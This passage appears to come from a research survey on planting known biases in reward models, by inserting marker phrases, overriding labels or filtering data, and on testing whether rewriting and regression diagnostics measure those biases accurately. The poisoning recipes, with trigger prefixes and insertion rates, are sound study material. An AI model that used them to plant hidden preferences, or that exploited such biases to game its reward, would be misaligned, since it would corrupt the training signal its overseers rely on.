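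Ng and colleagues planted a single strength of bias by keeping the training probability at 0.8. They varied the corresponding probability in the test data from 0.1 to 0.8 to test how much the bias harmed the reward model as the phrase became a less reliable guide. Their remedy trains an encoder to split its representation of a text into a part independent of the phrase and a part that may depend on it, then trains the reward model only on the independent part.

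For comparison, they trained an "oracle" reward model on the same dataset without the inserted phrases. Over eight random trials, the remedy stayed within 0.05 of the oracle's performance at every test level, while the ordinary reward model differed from it by more than 0.15 at some levels. The table shows each reward model's lowest accuracy across the test levels.

| Reward model | Worst-case accuracy |
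|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' remedy | 0.63 |
| Penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking* | 0.54 |
| Random scores | 0.49 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.47 |

The ordinary model did slightly worse than random scores, so the phrase influenced it strongly. But these were small reward models built on BERT embeddings, and they seem to have predicted correctness poorly even without the phrase. If the remedy's worst accuracy was 0.63 and it stayed within 0.05 of the oracle, the oracle was probably right only about two-thirds of the time at that level. A marker has more influence when the reward model has little else to base its scores on, so a stronger reward model trained on the same pairs might have relied on the phrase less.

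### Markers that never lose

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used a simpler rule. They added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to chosen responses with probability 0.1 and never to rejected ones. The response with the prefix therefore always wins, so its win probability p is 1 and its log-odds of winning, ln(p/(1 − p)), are infinite, even though only about 10% of pairs contain the prefix.

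No finite bonus fits such data best. If the marker adds w points to the reward, an otherwise evenly matched pair with the marker in the chosen response contributes a loss of −log σ(w), which is 0.13 at w = 2, 0.02 at w = 4 and 0.002 at w = 6. Raising w always lowers the loss, though by less and less, so the size of the bias depends on what stops w from growing.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can stop the marker's bonus w from growing indefinitely. Suppose a tenth of the pairs have the marker, all of them are evenly matched, and training adds λw²/2 to the loss. At the best w, a slight increase in the bonus reduces the rest of the loss by as much as it raises the penalty, so 0.1 × σ(−w) = λw. This gives w = 1.63 for λ = 0.01, 3.36 for λ = 0.001, and 5.25 for λ = 0.0001. The same data can therefore plant a moderate or a very strong bias, depending on λ.

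The other limit is the length of training. With plain gradient descent and no penalty, training ten times as long adds about 2.3 points once w is large. Liu and colleagues trained for a single pass over the data, with a learning rate chosen for good general performance. The strength of their planted bias was a by-product of those choices, so nobody could have calculated it from the figure of 0.1.

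Their reward model also differs from those described so far because it takes both responses as input and returns the probability that one is better, so neither response has its own score. A reference effect can still be computed, but only as the change in log-odds when a script adds the prefix to one of the responses.

Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy, which enlarged the training data by pairing prompts with responses written for other prompts. A response written for the prompt is labeled better than one that was not, and two responses written for other prompts are labeled a tie. As a result, a response with the prefix often loses to one without it, so the prefix predicts the label much less well.

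To test this, they sampled 8 or 64 responses to each prompt from a language model, added the prefix to each response with a probability between 5% and 50%, and had the reward model pick the best. The prefix affected the ordinary reward model's picks more than those of the model trained on the enlarged data.

Picking the best of many responses is a poor way to measure the size of a bias. At an injection rate of 5%, a reward model that ignored the prefix would pick a response with it 5% of the time. One that always preferred the prefix would do so 34% of the time with 8 responses and 96% of the time with 64. The figure for 8 is only 34% because the other 66% of sets contain no response with the prefix. At an injection rate of 50%, the same model would pick a response with the prefix 99.6% of the time with just 8 responses, so a strong bias and an enormous one look the same. In *Alignment Tampering*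 (2026), which used a different marker, the keyword "AI", reward models trained with RRM and two other methods meant to make them robust still favoured responses containing it.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) planted biases toward bold text and lists at several strengths. They took responses with this formatting, made a copy of each without it, and always labelled the formatted version as preferred. They added small numbers of these pairs to a preference dataset from which they had removed all examples of the formatting. To measure the resulting bias, they counted how often the reward model preferred the formatted version in 200 new pairs per feature that differed only in formatting.

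| Planted pairs added | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not given | 79.5% |

The best-fitting bonus is infinite in every row except the first, so the differences between the other rows come from how far training got. The smallest dose of list pairs, at most about 100 pairs, produced most of the effect, whereas bold text needed five times that dose before the preference became strong. When Zhang and colleagues planted both biases at once, with 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs, the figure for bold text was 83.0% instead of 88.0%. With 200 test pairs, this difference could easily be chance, though it might mean that planted biases interfere with each other.

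These percentages are a better measure than the best of 64 responses, but they don't measure the effect's size in points. A reward model that added 0.01 points for bold text on every prompt would score the bold version higher 100% of the time. One that added 5 points on 80% of prompts and subtracted 1 on the rest would score it higher only 80% of the time.

### Overriding labels

Experimenters can also plant a bias by changing the preference labels rather than the text. They take the pairs in which only one response has the marker, randomly select a share r of them, and label the marked response as preferred, leaving all other labels unchanged. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) took this general approach in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, altering 6.56% of 15,000 labels to favour long responses and 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones.

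An override makes the marked response win in a fraction r of pairs and leaves its probability of winning at σ(q) in the rest, so its overall probability of winning is r + (1 − r)σ(q). The table compares an override of r = 0.6 with an 80/20 insertion.

| Quality advantage q | Wins without planting | Wins with 80/20 insertion | Wins with override | Log-odds added by override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
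| −2 | 12% | 35% | 65% | 2.61 |
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 1.39 |
| +2 | 88% | 97% | 95% | 0.99 |

The two recipes give the same results on evenly matched pairs but differ sharply when the marked response is clearly worse. The insertion leaves the effect of quality unchanged, so the worse response usually loses. The override is applied at random, regardless of quality, so the worse response wins almost two-thirds of the time. The log-odds added by the override grow without limit as the marked response gets worse, and fall towards ln(1/(1 − r)), or 0.92, as it gets better.

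A reward model cannot reproduce this pattern exactly, because it scores each response without seeing the other one, and the pattern requires a bonus that depends on the difference in quality between the two. Training produces a compromise that depends on which pairs are in the data, so the same r gives different biases on different datasets. If the three quality gaps in the table were equally common and the reward model kept its original judgement of quality, the best single bonus would be about 2.10 points. If all pairs were evenly matched, it would be 1.39.

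Planting a bias may also make the reward model worse at judging quality. Moving from q = −2 to q = +2 raises a response's log-odds of winning by 4 in the original data, but by only 2.4 in the overridden pairs. The reward model can fit the overridden pairs better by giving quality less weight in general, or by giving a larger bonus to poor responses than to good ones. The first damages the model, and the second makes the reference effect depend on which responses the experimenters use to measure it.

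The share r is also easy to confuse with the share of labels that change. If the marked response had already won, the override doesn't change the label. On evenly matched pairs with r = 0.6, only 30% of labels change. Experimenters who report a "flip rate" should say which share they mean.

### Skewing which pairs enter the data

The remaining method leaves the human-written text and labels unchanged. Experimenters start with a large pool of pairs and drop some of those in which the marked response lost. If they keep a share a of its wins and a share b of its losses, its odds of winning in the remaining data are a/b times the original odds. Keeping every win and a quarter of the losses adds ln 4 to the log-odds at every quality gap, as an 80/20 insertion does. If they keep no losses, the marked response always wins, so no finite bonus fits the data best.

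Selection is probably the method closest to how biases arise by accident, since every example is real. Its weakness is that other features correlate with the marker. Suppose the marker is a list, and the response with the list is longer in 90% of pairs. If the experimenters filter evenly matched pairs so that lists win 80% of the time, the longer response wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A reward model might then learn to favour length, lists or both. A diagnostic that reported a length bias could therefore be right, even though the experimenters meant to plant a list bias.

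Something similar may have happened in another experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues. They turned reviews into preference data by asking for a review's sentiment and treating the correct label as the chosen response. They filtered reviews from Yelp, a site where people rate local businesses, so that all positive reviews were linked to food. They then trained a language model against an ordinary reward model and measured how strongly each topic pushed its answers towards "positive". The figure was +7.31 for food, but +18.88 for price and −15.54 for service. Perhaps the filtering changed how often the other topics appeared in positive reviews, or perhaps the price and service effects existed already. Training a language model in the same way on an equal number of unfiltered reviews would help distinguish these explanations.

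The topic is also part of the prompt, since the response is only the word "positive" or "negative". A script that inserts a marker into the response would not measure this bias. The experimenters would have to edit the review in the prompt and record how the score gap between the two answers changed.

The filter can be stricter still. Ng and colleagues kept positive shoe reviews associated with colour and negative ones associated with size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar filter for training a language model, not a reward model, on restaurant reviews. The filter keeps positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that do not, which leaves 4,038 training examples. The paper uses 4,279 counter-examples for testing, which is sensible because they show what the model does when the link between topic and sentiment is reversed.

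### Measuring the reference effect

Only the added constant fixes the size of the bias in advance, so for the other recipes experimenters need the reference effect. They should measure it on responses that were not used in training and do not yet contain the marker. Wang and colleagues measure the strength of a bias in much the same way in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, but they use a language model to make the edits, whereas a script makes the same edit every time and changes nothing else.

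Sampling error is easy to control. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 0.8 points from one response to the next, 500 responses give a 95% margin of about ±0.07 points. The choice of responses is a more likely source of error. Weak answers may gain more from the marker than strong ones, as could happen after a label override, and the effect may differ between kinds of prompt. Experimenters should therefore test a diagnostic on the same mix of prompts and responses they used to measure the reference effect.

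Inserting and removing the marker can also give different averages, because insertion uses responses that did not have the marker and removal uses responses that did, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Only insertion makes sense for a prefix that no one would write by accident. Both are possible for lists or bold text, and their results are worth reporting separately.

Even a scripted edit can do more than add the marker. If a response already begins "Sure, here are three ideas", putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of it makes it clumsy, and the reward model may lower the score for that reason. Experimenters can estimate this penalty by inserting a different opening of about the same length that was not used to plant the bias. If that opening lowers the score by 0.3 points and the marker raises it by 1.1, the effect of the marker phrase itself is probably closer to 1.4.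 A test that rewrites the response to include the phrase smoothly could then correctly measure an effect larger than 1.1.

### Building a clean twin

The reference effect combines the planted bias with any preference the reward model would have had anyway. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with no planted pairs and with all bold text removed from the training data, and it still preferred the bold version 57.5% of the time. They call this a significant remaining bias, although the margin of error with 200 pairs is about ±7 percentage points.

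If a reward model still shows a preference after every relevant example is removed from its training data, the preference may come from the language model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models and found that they inherit representations from the language models they are initialised from. A clean twin should therefore start from the same language model as the model with the planted bias, and use the same training settings and number of pairs.

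Making a clean model by deleting every pair that contains the marker can remove much of the data. When Zhang and colleagues deleted all pairs with bold text or lists, they lost 57% of their dataset, and accuracy on the harder chat questions of a standard benchmark fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Any difference between such a model and one with the planted bias could come from the missing data.

For the insertion recipe, experimenters can train the twin on the original text, as Ng and colleagues did for their oracle, or insert the marker just as often but divide it evenly between chosen and rejected responses. The second kind of twin is the better control for most purposes because both models have seen the marker equally often, and only its association with chosen responses differs. A twin trained on the original text has never seen the marker and might respond to it unpredictably, and subtracting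 that response would distort the estimate of the planting's effect.

When a bias is planted by overriding labels, comparing the biased model with a twin trained on the original labels measures the combined effect of the marker and the extra label errors. Comparing it with a second twin, trained with the same number of labels changed at random, helps separate the two effects.

Subtracting the twin's reference effect from the planted model's gives the part of the effect that planting caused. A diagnostic is run only on the planted model, though, so its estimate should match that model's total effect. If the marker adds 1.6 points in the planted model and 0.3 in the twin, planting added 1.3, but the diagnostic should report 1.6.

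### Seeds, strengths and ordinary accuracy

Two reward models trained on the same data can still differ, because training involves random choices such as the order of the pairs. A number called a seed controls these choices. Repeating the planting with several seeds shows whether a diagnostic succeeds in general or only on one network. Each model needs its own reference effect, because the marker might be worth 1.0 points in one model and 1.8 in another. Compared with a single reference effect, a perfect diagnostic would then appear inconsistent.

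Testing several strengths shows how weak a bias can be before a diagnostic misses it. The insertion recipe suits this best because its predicted effect is finite and easy to adjust. Strengths close to those of known imbalances seem especially useful. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted 65.5% for lists, which is 0.64 in log-odds, and 54.4% for jargon, which is 0.18. An 80/20 split is more than twice as strong as the list imbalance in log-odds, and designs in which the marker never loses are stronger still. A diagnostic that detects only markers this strong could miss most imbalances of ordinary size.

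The series should include a strength of zero to catch false positives. For the insertion recipe, this is the twin with evenly divided markers. At low strengths, the reference effect also shows whether the reward model learned the bias at all. If it didn't, a diagnostic should not be penalized for missing it.

Finally, the planted model should judge ordinary pairs as well as its twin does. The test pairs must have the marker in both responses or in neither, since a biased model will make more mistakes when only one response has it. With 2,000 pairs and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points would be clear but a drop of 1 point would not. Scoring the same pairs with both models makes the comparison more precise, because experimenters can look only at the pairs on which the two disagree. If accuracy falls, a weaker planting or a smaller share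 of altered pairs may restore it. If the drop remains, the diagnostic is being tested on a reward model that is worse at recognising good answers, which may also change the diagnostic's estimates of every other feature.

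## Whether rewriting tests measure a known effect correctly

A script can insert a marker, but making a response more polite or less vague requires a language model, which usually makes other changes too, and the reward model responds to all of them. Reber and colleagues designed double rewriting to cancel out the extra changes. They tested it mainly where they expected the true effect to be close to zero, and it did well. Those results are good evidence that it avoids one kind of false alarm, but they provide little evidence that it would measure a real bias at its full size.

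### The effect to be estimated

Suppose every response existed in two versions, y(1) with the feature and y(0) without it, identical in every other way. If R(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the average treatment effect (ATE) of the feature is

ATE = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))],

where E means the average over prompts and responses. If a polite opening adds 0.3 points to half of the responses and 0.7 to the rest, its ATE is 0.5.

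The term comes from medical trials, where each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. Here the missing outcome is the score the reward model would have given to a response that nobody wrote.

Researchers also average the effect over only the responses that already have the feature (the effect on the treated, or ATT) or only those that lack it (the effect on the untreated, or ATU). If a share p of the responses has the feature, ATE = p × ATT + (1 − p) × ATU. Removing a scripted marker measures the ATT, and inserting it measures the ATU. A diagnostic that estimates one of these could look wrong if experimenters compare its estimate with the other.

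### Three estimators

The naive estimator is the simple difference in average score between responses with the feature and responses without it.

The other two need a rewriter. Let Re(y, 1) be the rewriter's version of y with the feature and Re(y, 0) its version without the feature. The table omits the prompt because it stays the same throughout.

| Estimator | If y has the feature | If y lacks the feature |
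|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) |
| Double rewrite (RATE) | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

Averaging the first column estimates the ATT, averaging the second estimates the ATU, and weighting these averages by p and 1 − p estimates the ATE. The double rewrite never uses the original's score.

Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o as the rewriter, told it to change only the feature, and then checked whether it had changed anything else. A second rewrite returns the feature to its starting value, so if the rewriter had changed nothing else, the scores after two rewrites should be distributed like the original scores. For sentiment in a set of chat responses, the two distributions differed. Anyone can run this check on an ordinary reward model, because it doesn't require knowing the true effect.

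### An example with typos worth two points

In one experiment, the feature is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have little effect on a reward model's score. Reber and colleagues added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". When asked to rewrite it to start with a consonant, GPT-4o dropped the "It" and also corrected the spelling. The table shows the scores for that review and for one that started with a consonant and had no added typos.

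| Review | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The naive estimate from these two reviews is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4 points. The single rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0.0 for the second, an average of −1.0. The double rewrite gives 0.0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05. Only the double rewrite keeps the effect of the typos out of the estimate for the vowel, because both texts it compares are spelled correctly.

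The size of the single rewrite's error follows from simple algebra. Suppose the rewriter's extra edits add g₁ points on average to responses that have the feature and g₀ points to responses that lack it. The single rewrite then gives

ATE + (1 − p) × g₀ − p × g₁.

If half of the reviews start with a vowel and only those have typos worth 2 points, g₁ is 2, g₀ is 0 and the error is −1. A vowel that truly added 0.5 points would then appear to subtract 0.5. If typos were equally common in both groups, the two error terms would cancel and the single rewrite would give the correct estimate.

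That cancellation is unlikely for a planted marker. If no ordinary response contains the marker, p is 0 and the estimate includes all of g₀. If a rewriter improves every response by 0.4 points, a marker that adds 1.0 points to the reward would appear to add 1.4, and a marker with no effect would look like a bias of 0.4.

### The two assumptions behind the double rewrite

Reber and colleagues divide everything about a response into three parts: the feature W, other properties Z that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and properties ξ that rewriting may change (such as spelling).

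Their first assumption is that rewriting draws a new ξ from the same distribution whether it adds or removes the feature. As stated, it also means that the spelling is, on average, as correct after a second rewrite as after the first.

The second assumption is additivity. The score must be the sum of one part that depends on W and Z and another that depends on ξ, so a typo lowers the score by the same number of points with or without the feature.

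The errors cancel because they contribute the same average amount to the score after one rewrite as after two. For a response that has the feature, the expected score is A(0, Z) + B after one rewrite and A(1, Z) + B after two. Here A is the part of the score that depends on the feature and the fixed properties Z, and B is the average contribution of the spelling the rewriter leaves behind. Subtracting the first score from the second removes B and leaves A(1, Z) − A(0, Z), the effect of the feature on the original response. The same argument works in the other direction for responses that lack the feature.

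From this, Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite is unbiased for all three averages and that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses halves the error. The proof requires scores with a finite range, independently sampled responses, and a population that contains responses both with and without the feature.

Without additivity, the subtraction still gives the feature's average effect on rewritten text, with whatever spelling and style the rewriter produces. Researchers need additivity to apply that number to the original responses. This matters for planted biases because experimenters usually measure the reference effect on the originals.

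### Tests with an expected effect of zero

For the full typo experiment, Reber and colleagues used IMDB film reviews and an open reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. In the reviews that started with a vowel, they varied the share of words with typos. As the share rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In another experiment, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, DistilBERT. Like a reward model, it takes a text and returns a number, here how likely the text is to be positive. Length should hardly affect that number. They sorted reviews into long positive, short positive, long negative and short negative, then sampled from the four groups in different proportions to make eleven datasets. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, every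 positive review was long and every negative one was short. They give the sample size as 9,374, although the counts for each dataset add up to about 9,148 after they dropped reviews that were too long for the classifier.

The naive estimate rose sharply with the correlation because comparing long reviews with short ones increasingly meant comparing positive reviews with negative ones. In the last dataset, the two comparisons are the same. Both rewriting estimators stayed close to zero, but the single rewrite drifted downwards as the correlation grew, while the double rewrite didn't. This drift would happen if GPT-4o made positive reviews read as slightly more positive and negative ones as slightly more negative, whatever length it was asked for.

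Both experiments plant a correlation in the evaluation data without changing the model. They test for false alarms, where an estimator reports an effect that the model doesn't have, so an estimator that always returned zero would pass both.

They also cannot test additivity, which matters only when the feature has an effect. If the feature has no effect on any text, whether badly or well spelled, the two scores in each pair have the same expected value as long as the first assumption holds.

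In a less prominent experiment, Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of helpfulness on the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, using 5,148 responses from the HelpSteer dataset. They varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, from none to a dataset in which every complex response was helpful. They did not know the size of the true effect, but expected it to be positive and to stay the same as the correlation changed. The naive estimate rose with the correlation, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double rewrite was the steadier of the two. This stability does not show that the rewriting estimates were the right size, because an estimator that always reported half of the true effect would have been just as stable.

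### Is the true effect really zero?

The researchers assumed the true effects in these experiments rather than measuring them. They acknowledge that their assumption about the sentiment classifier depends on its training data having no strong link between length and sentiment. The vowel assumption is plausible, but a script cannot check it, because changing a review's first letter requires different words. Some of the rewritten reviews start with "Arguably", "Ultimately" or "Oh boy", which might raise or lower a reward model's score for reasons unrelated to vowels.

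The researchers could have measured the effect of the typos exactly. They had each review with and without the added typos, so scoring both versions would have shown how many points the typos took off. They could then have used the double rewrite to estimate the same effect and compared the results. This would have tested whether the double rewrite recovers a non-zero effect on an ordinary reward model, without a planted bias.

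Planting a marker in the reward model would also let experimenters control the size of the effect. They could train models whose reference effects are, for example, 0, 0.4, 1.4 and 2.2 points, run all three estimators on each, and plot the estimates against the reference effects. An accurate estimator would give a straight line through zero with a slope of 1. A slope of 0.7 would mean that the estimator underestimates every effect by 30%. Experimenters could also keep the typos in the evaluation data, to test in the same experiment whether an estimator can ignore a planted correlation and still measure a planted bias.

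Apparently no one has yet published a test of this kind for the double rewrite. Bharadwaj and colleagues later used the method to build the exaggerated pairs that they gave to people and to ordinary reward models. Imperfect rewriting matters less in this comparison, because people could also see any leftover difference between the two versions. The comparison shows where reward models' preferences on a pair differ from people's, but not whether the estimated effect of a feature is the right size.

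The missing test matters for claims about real reward models. Reber and colleagues compared FsfairX with a reward model from the company NCSOFT, whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including length bias. With double rewrites, they measured a smaller improvement on length than with the naive method. This result may well be right, but if double rewriting shrinks all length effects, it would also shrink the difference between the two models.

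### When the rewriter removes the marker

Language models tend to tidy text, and they may treat a marker as a mistake to correct. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang and colleagues found that a leading reward model often scores a response higher if it has three spaces between words. Testing a planted bias like that would depend on the rewriter producing text that it would normally correct.

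Suppose the marker adds 1.2 points, and the rewriter puts it in 80% of the versions that should have it and leaves it in 10% of those that should not. The double rewrite then measures an effect of 1.2 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.84 points, an effect recovery of 0.70, even if both assumptions hold for everything else.

With a scripted marker, this problem is easy to detect and can often be corrected. A script can count how often the marker appears in each set of rewrites, and dividing 0.84 by the difference between the two rates, 0.70, gives back 1.2. Medical researchers make the same correction when some patients in a trial don't take the drug. The correction assumes that the marker affects the reward as much in the responses where the rewriter failed as in the others. Discarding the failed pairs is simpler but relies on a similar assumption, because the remaining responses may be the ones where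 the marker fits naturally.

The rewriter can also delete a planted marker while editing for another feature. If someone tests politeness and the polite responses happen to contain the marker more often, the single-rewrite estimate for politeness includes the effect of losing the marker, just as the estimate for the vowel included the effect of the typos. The double rewrite avoids this because the marker is missing from both versions. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the marker matters until someone tests the marker itself.

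Features without a fixed form need a different check. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) includes both kinds. In its mathematics problems, the misleading feature is a single sentence of opinion, so removing or replacing it is an exact edit. In its professional biographies, the feature is gender, and Claude Opus has to change pronouns, titles, first names and even names in email addresses. A second model, Claude Sonnet, then judges each rewrite using only the input text, the rewrite and the target. If the judge makes mistakes, they will carry over into the corrected estimate.

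Scripts also need checking when the feature isn't a fixed phrase. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses rules that each delete one behaviour from a response and keep the rest word for word. The rule for closing summaries changed 10,907 responses and never deleted the line with the answer. But 13% of the sentences that the disclaimer rule removed were not disclaimers, so a reference effect measured with that rule would include the value of those sentences too.

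### When the effect depends on quality

A planted marker may raise the reward more in a poor response than in a good one, for example when experimenters plant it by overriding labels. This violates additivity because the marker's effect depends on the response's quality, which the rewriter changes.

Suppose half of the responses are poor and half are good, and the marker adds 2 points to the reward of a poor response and 1 to that of a good one. The reference effect, averaged over the original responses, is 1.5. If the rewriter polishes every poor response into a good one, the double rewrite measures the marker only in good responses and gives 1.0. More data would not help, because the estimate is precise but applies to the rewritten responses instead of the originals.

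Experimenters can test for this cause by running the script on both the original and the rewritten responses. If the script gives 1.5 on the originals and 1.0 on the rewritten ones, the double rewrite has correctly measured the marker's effect on the text it produced, and the polishing accounts for the whole gap. If the script gives 1.5 on both and the double rewrite still gives 1.0, the gap has another cause, perhaps how often the rewriter inserts the marker. This comparison isn't possible when testing an ordinary reward model for a feature like helpfulness, because no script can add helpfulness to a response.

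### When the second rewrite cannot undo the first

Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen examples from the helpfulness experiment, which suggest another way a rewriting test can miss an effect. One response summarised a conversation about treating anxiety and scored 0.164 on ArmoRM's scale, where most scores are between 0.03 and 0.2. The unhelpful version, "There are pills and talking.", scored 0.047. GPT-4o then had to make that sentence helpful again without seeing the original. It asked for more details, and that response scored 0.040. The estimated effect of helpfulness for this example is therefore +0.117 with the single rewrite and −0.007 with the double rewrite.

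Seven of the eight examples were originally labelled helpful. Averaged over those seven, the single rewrite gives +0.038 and the double rewrite gives almost exactly zero. Seven responses are far too few to estimate the effect, and at least one looks mislabelled, since it consists only of the words "Horse racing". The pattern is still worrying, because the double rewrite compares two texts that both lack the information deleted by the first rewrite.

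The right estimate depends on what counts as helpfulness. If helpfulness includes the deleted information, the double rewrite cancels part of the effect it is supposed to measure. But if it means only tone and directness, losing the information is an unwanted edit that the double rewrite should cancel. Reber and colleagues accept that rewriting instructions always leave some such ambiguity. They also exclude datasets where a feature makes no sense for many responses, after GPT-4o turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size".

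A marker such as a fixed opening phrase avoids the problem, because the rewriter can restore it without any information about the original. A good result on a fixed phrase would therefore be little evidence of how well the double rewrite handles helpfulness. A planted preference for responses with a worked example would be a harder and more informative test, but experimenters would have to write the examples in advance so that a script could insert and remove them.

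### Other ways to build the pairs

Wang and colleagues also compare two rewritten texts, but they make both from the original, adding the feature in one and removing it in the other. Their estimate is R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)). Both texts have been rewritten once, whereas the double rewrite compares a text rewritten once with a text rewritten twice. For validation and for their final results, they used rewriters from three companies, reasoning that an effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from one model's habits. This is a sensible precaution, but all three models may share a habit such as fixing typos.

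Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, propose another comparison, between an edit that changes the feature and one that changes only the wording. This is needed because editing a feature always changes the wording too. They study language models that answer questions, but their argument also applies to reward models. In 919 medical questions, changing the patient's gender changed a model's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the second figure, a researcher might have concluded that the model was biased by gender.

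For a reward model, the corresponding estimate for a response without the feature is the score of the version with the feature added minus the score of a paraphrase. The invented example below compares the four designs. The response lacks a marker worth 1 point and has typos that lower its score by 2 points, so the correct estimate is always 1.0. The columns show three rewriters that behave differently.

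| Design | Fixes all typos | Fixes half of the remaining typos each time | Fixes all typos, but returns text unchanged if it already fits the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Double rewrite | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Add and remove separately | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Add, compared with a paraphrase | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The double rewrite fails with the second rewriter because the text improves with each rewrite. The remaining typos lower the score by 1 point after one rewrite and by 0.5 after two, so the version without the marker has an unfair advantage of half a point. Adding and removing the marker in separate rewrites fails with the third rewriter because the response already lacks the marker. The instruction to remove it changes nothing, so the typos remain in that version only.

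The paraphrase comparison does best here only because the example assumes that paraphrasing fixes as many typos as adding the marker does. In practice, the amount of editing matters. Yang and colleagues had a model answer triage questions about patients. When they increased the share of words that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% for one question and from 5% to 13% for another. They therefore tell the paraphrasing model to change about as much of the text as the edit under test does. A paraphrase can also change the meaning by accident, which makes the comparison stricter than it should be.

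Unlike the vowel and length experiments, this one included a case with an obvious effect. The researchers changed the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. Two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far more often than after a paraphrase. Adding one year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer, had almost no effect beyond that of a paraphrase. These checks show that the method can distinguish a huge effect from none, but not whether it would measure a moderate one accurately.

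He and colleagues use single rewrites in both directions. They count an explanation as faithful only if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response raises its score and removing it from the higher-scoring one lowers its score. If rewriting by itself adds g points, the first condition is too easy to meet and the second is too hard. For example, if g were 0.6, removing a behaviour worth 0.5 points would still raise the score, so a real bias smaller than g would fail the test. This fits their results, in which adding succeeded more often than removing in 21 of 24 combinations of reward model and explainer, usually by a few percentage points. Another possible explanation is that language models are better at adding a behaviour than at removing one.

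### Rewriting compared with generated counterfactuals

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough comparison of rewriting with known effects, tests classifiers on texts generated from explicit causal models. In one of its three datasets, equations determine a job applicant's gender, education, work experience and other properties. GPT-4o writes a personal statement from those values, following a fixed outline and a set of facts about the person. To find the effect of a property, the researchers change its value, recalculate every property that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write a new statement with the same outline and facts. They take the resulting change in a classifier's prediction as the true effect.

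They compared estimates from several methods with these true effects, on five models. One method used a language model to edit the original text. Another searched a pool of existing texts for the closest match with the changed property, judging similarity with a network trained on the same task.

| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Correct ordering of effects (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Editing by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
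| Best matching method | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The ordering score measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a prediction. If ties are rare, guessing would score about 0.5, so editing did no better than guessing on this measure.

Part of the gap comes from how Toker and colleagues define the true effect. Changing an applicant's gender in their causal model also changes education and work experience, because the equations link them. The editing model was allowed to change such properties, but it had to guess how. Editing by a language model had beaten matching on an earlier benchmark, where people had edited short restaurant reviews by hand. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which is a different skill from predicting what a causal model would generate.

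Their experiment also used single edits, so it doesn't show how much a second rewrite would have helped. A reward model with a planted marker would make the comparison fairer to rewriting, because inserting the marker by script changes nothing else in the response. Any remaining error would come from the rewriter, the estimator or chance.

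## Whether regression recovers a planted feature

A regression needs no rewriter, so it avoids accidental edits. But responses with a given feature usually differ from the rest in other ways, and a regression can control only for differences that someone has measured. No published study appears to have tested a regression on a trained reward model with a planted bias. Simple arithmetic shows where such a regression would go wrong, and experiments in neighbouring fields suggest roughly how large the errors might be.

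### Regressions on scores and on choices

One kind of regression explains scores:

score = constant for the prompt + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + error.

Each f is 1 if the response has a certain feature and 0 if not, and each β is that feature's coefficient, in points. The constant allows for prompts whose responses all score high or all score low.

The other kind explains which of two responses won:

log-odds that A beats B = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …

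Here d is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. If the reward model picked the winners, α is in points, like β. Usually people picked them, and then the regression describes the training data rather than the reward model. For example, planting a bias with an 80/20 insertion adds 1.39 to the log-odds in the data, but the reward model might learn a bonus of only 0.9. A regression on the labels that gave 1.39 would be right about the data but overstate the reward model's bias by about half.

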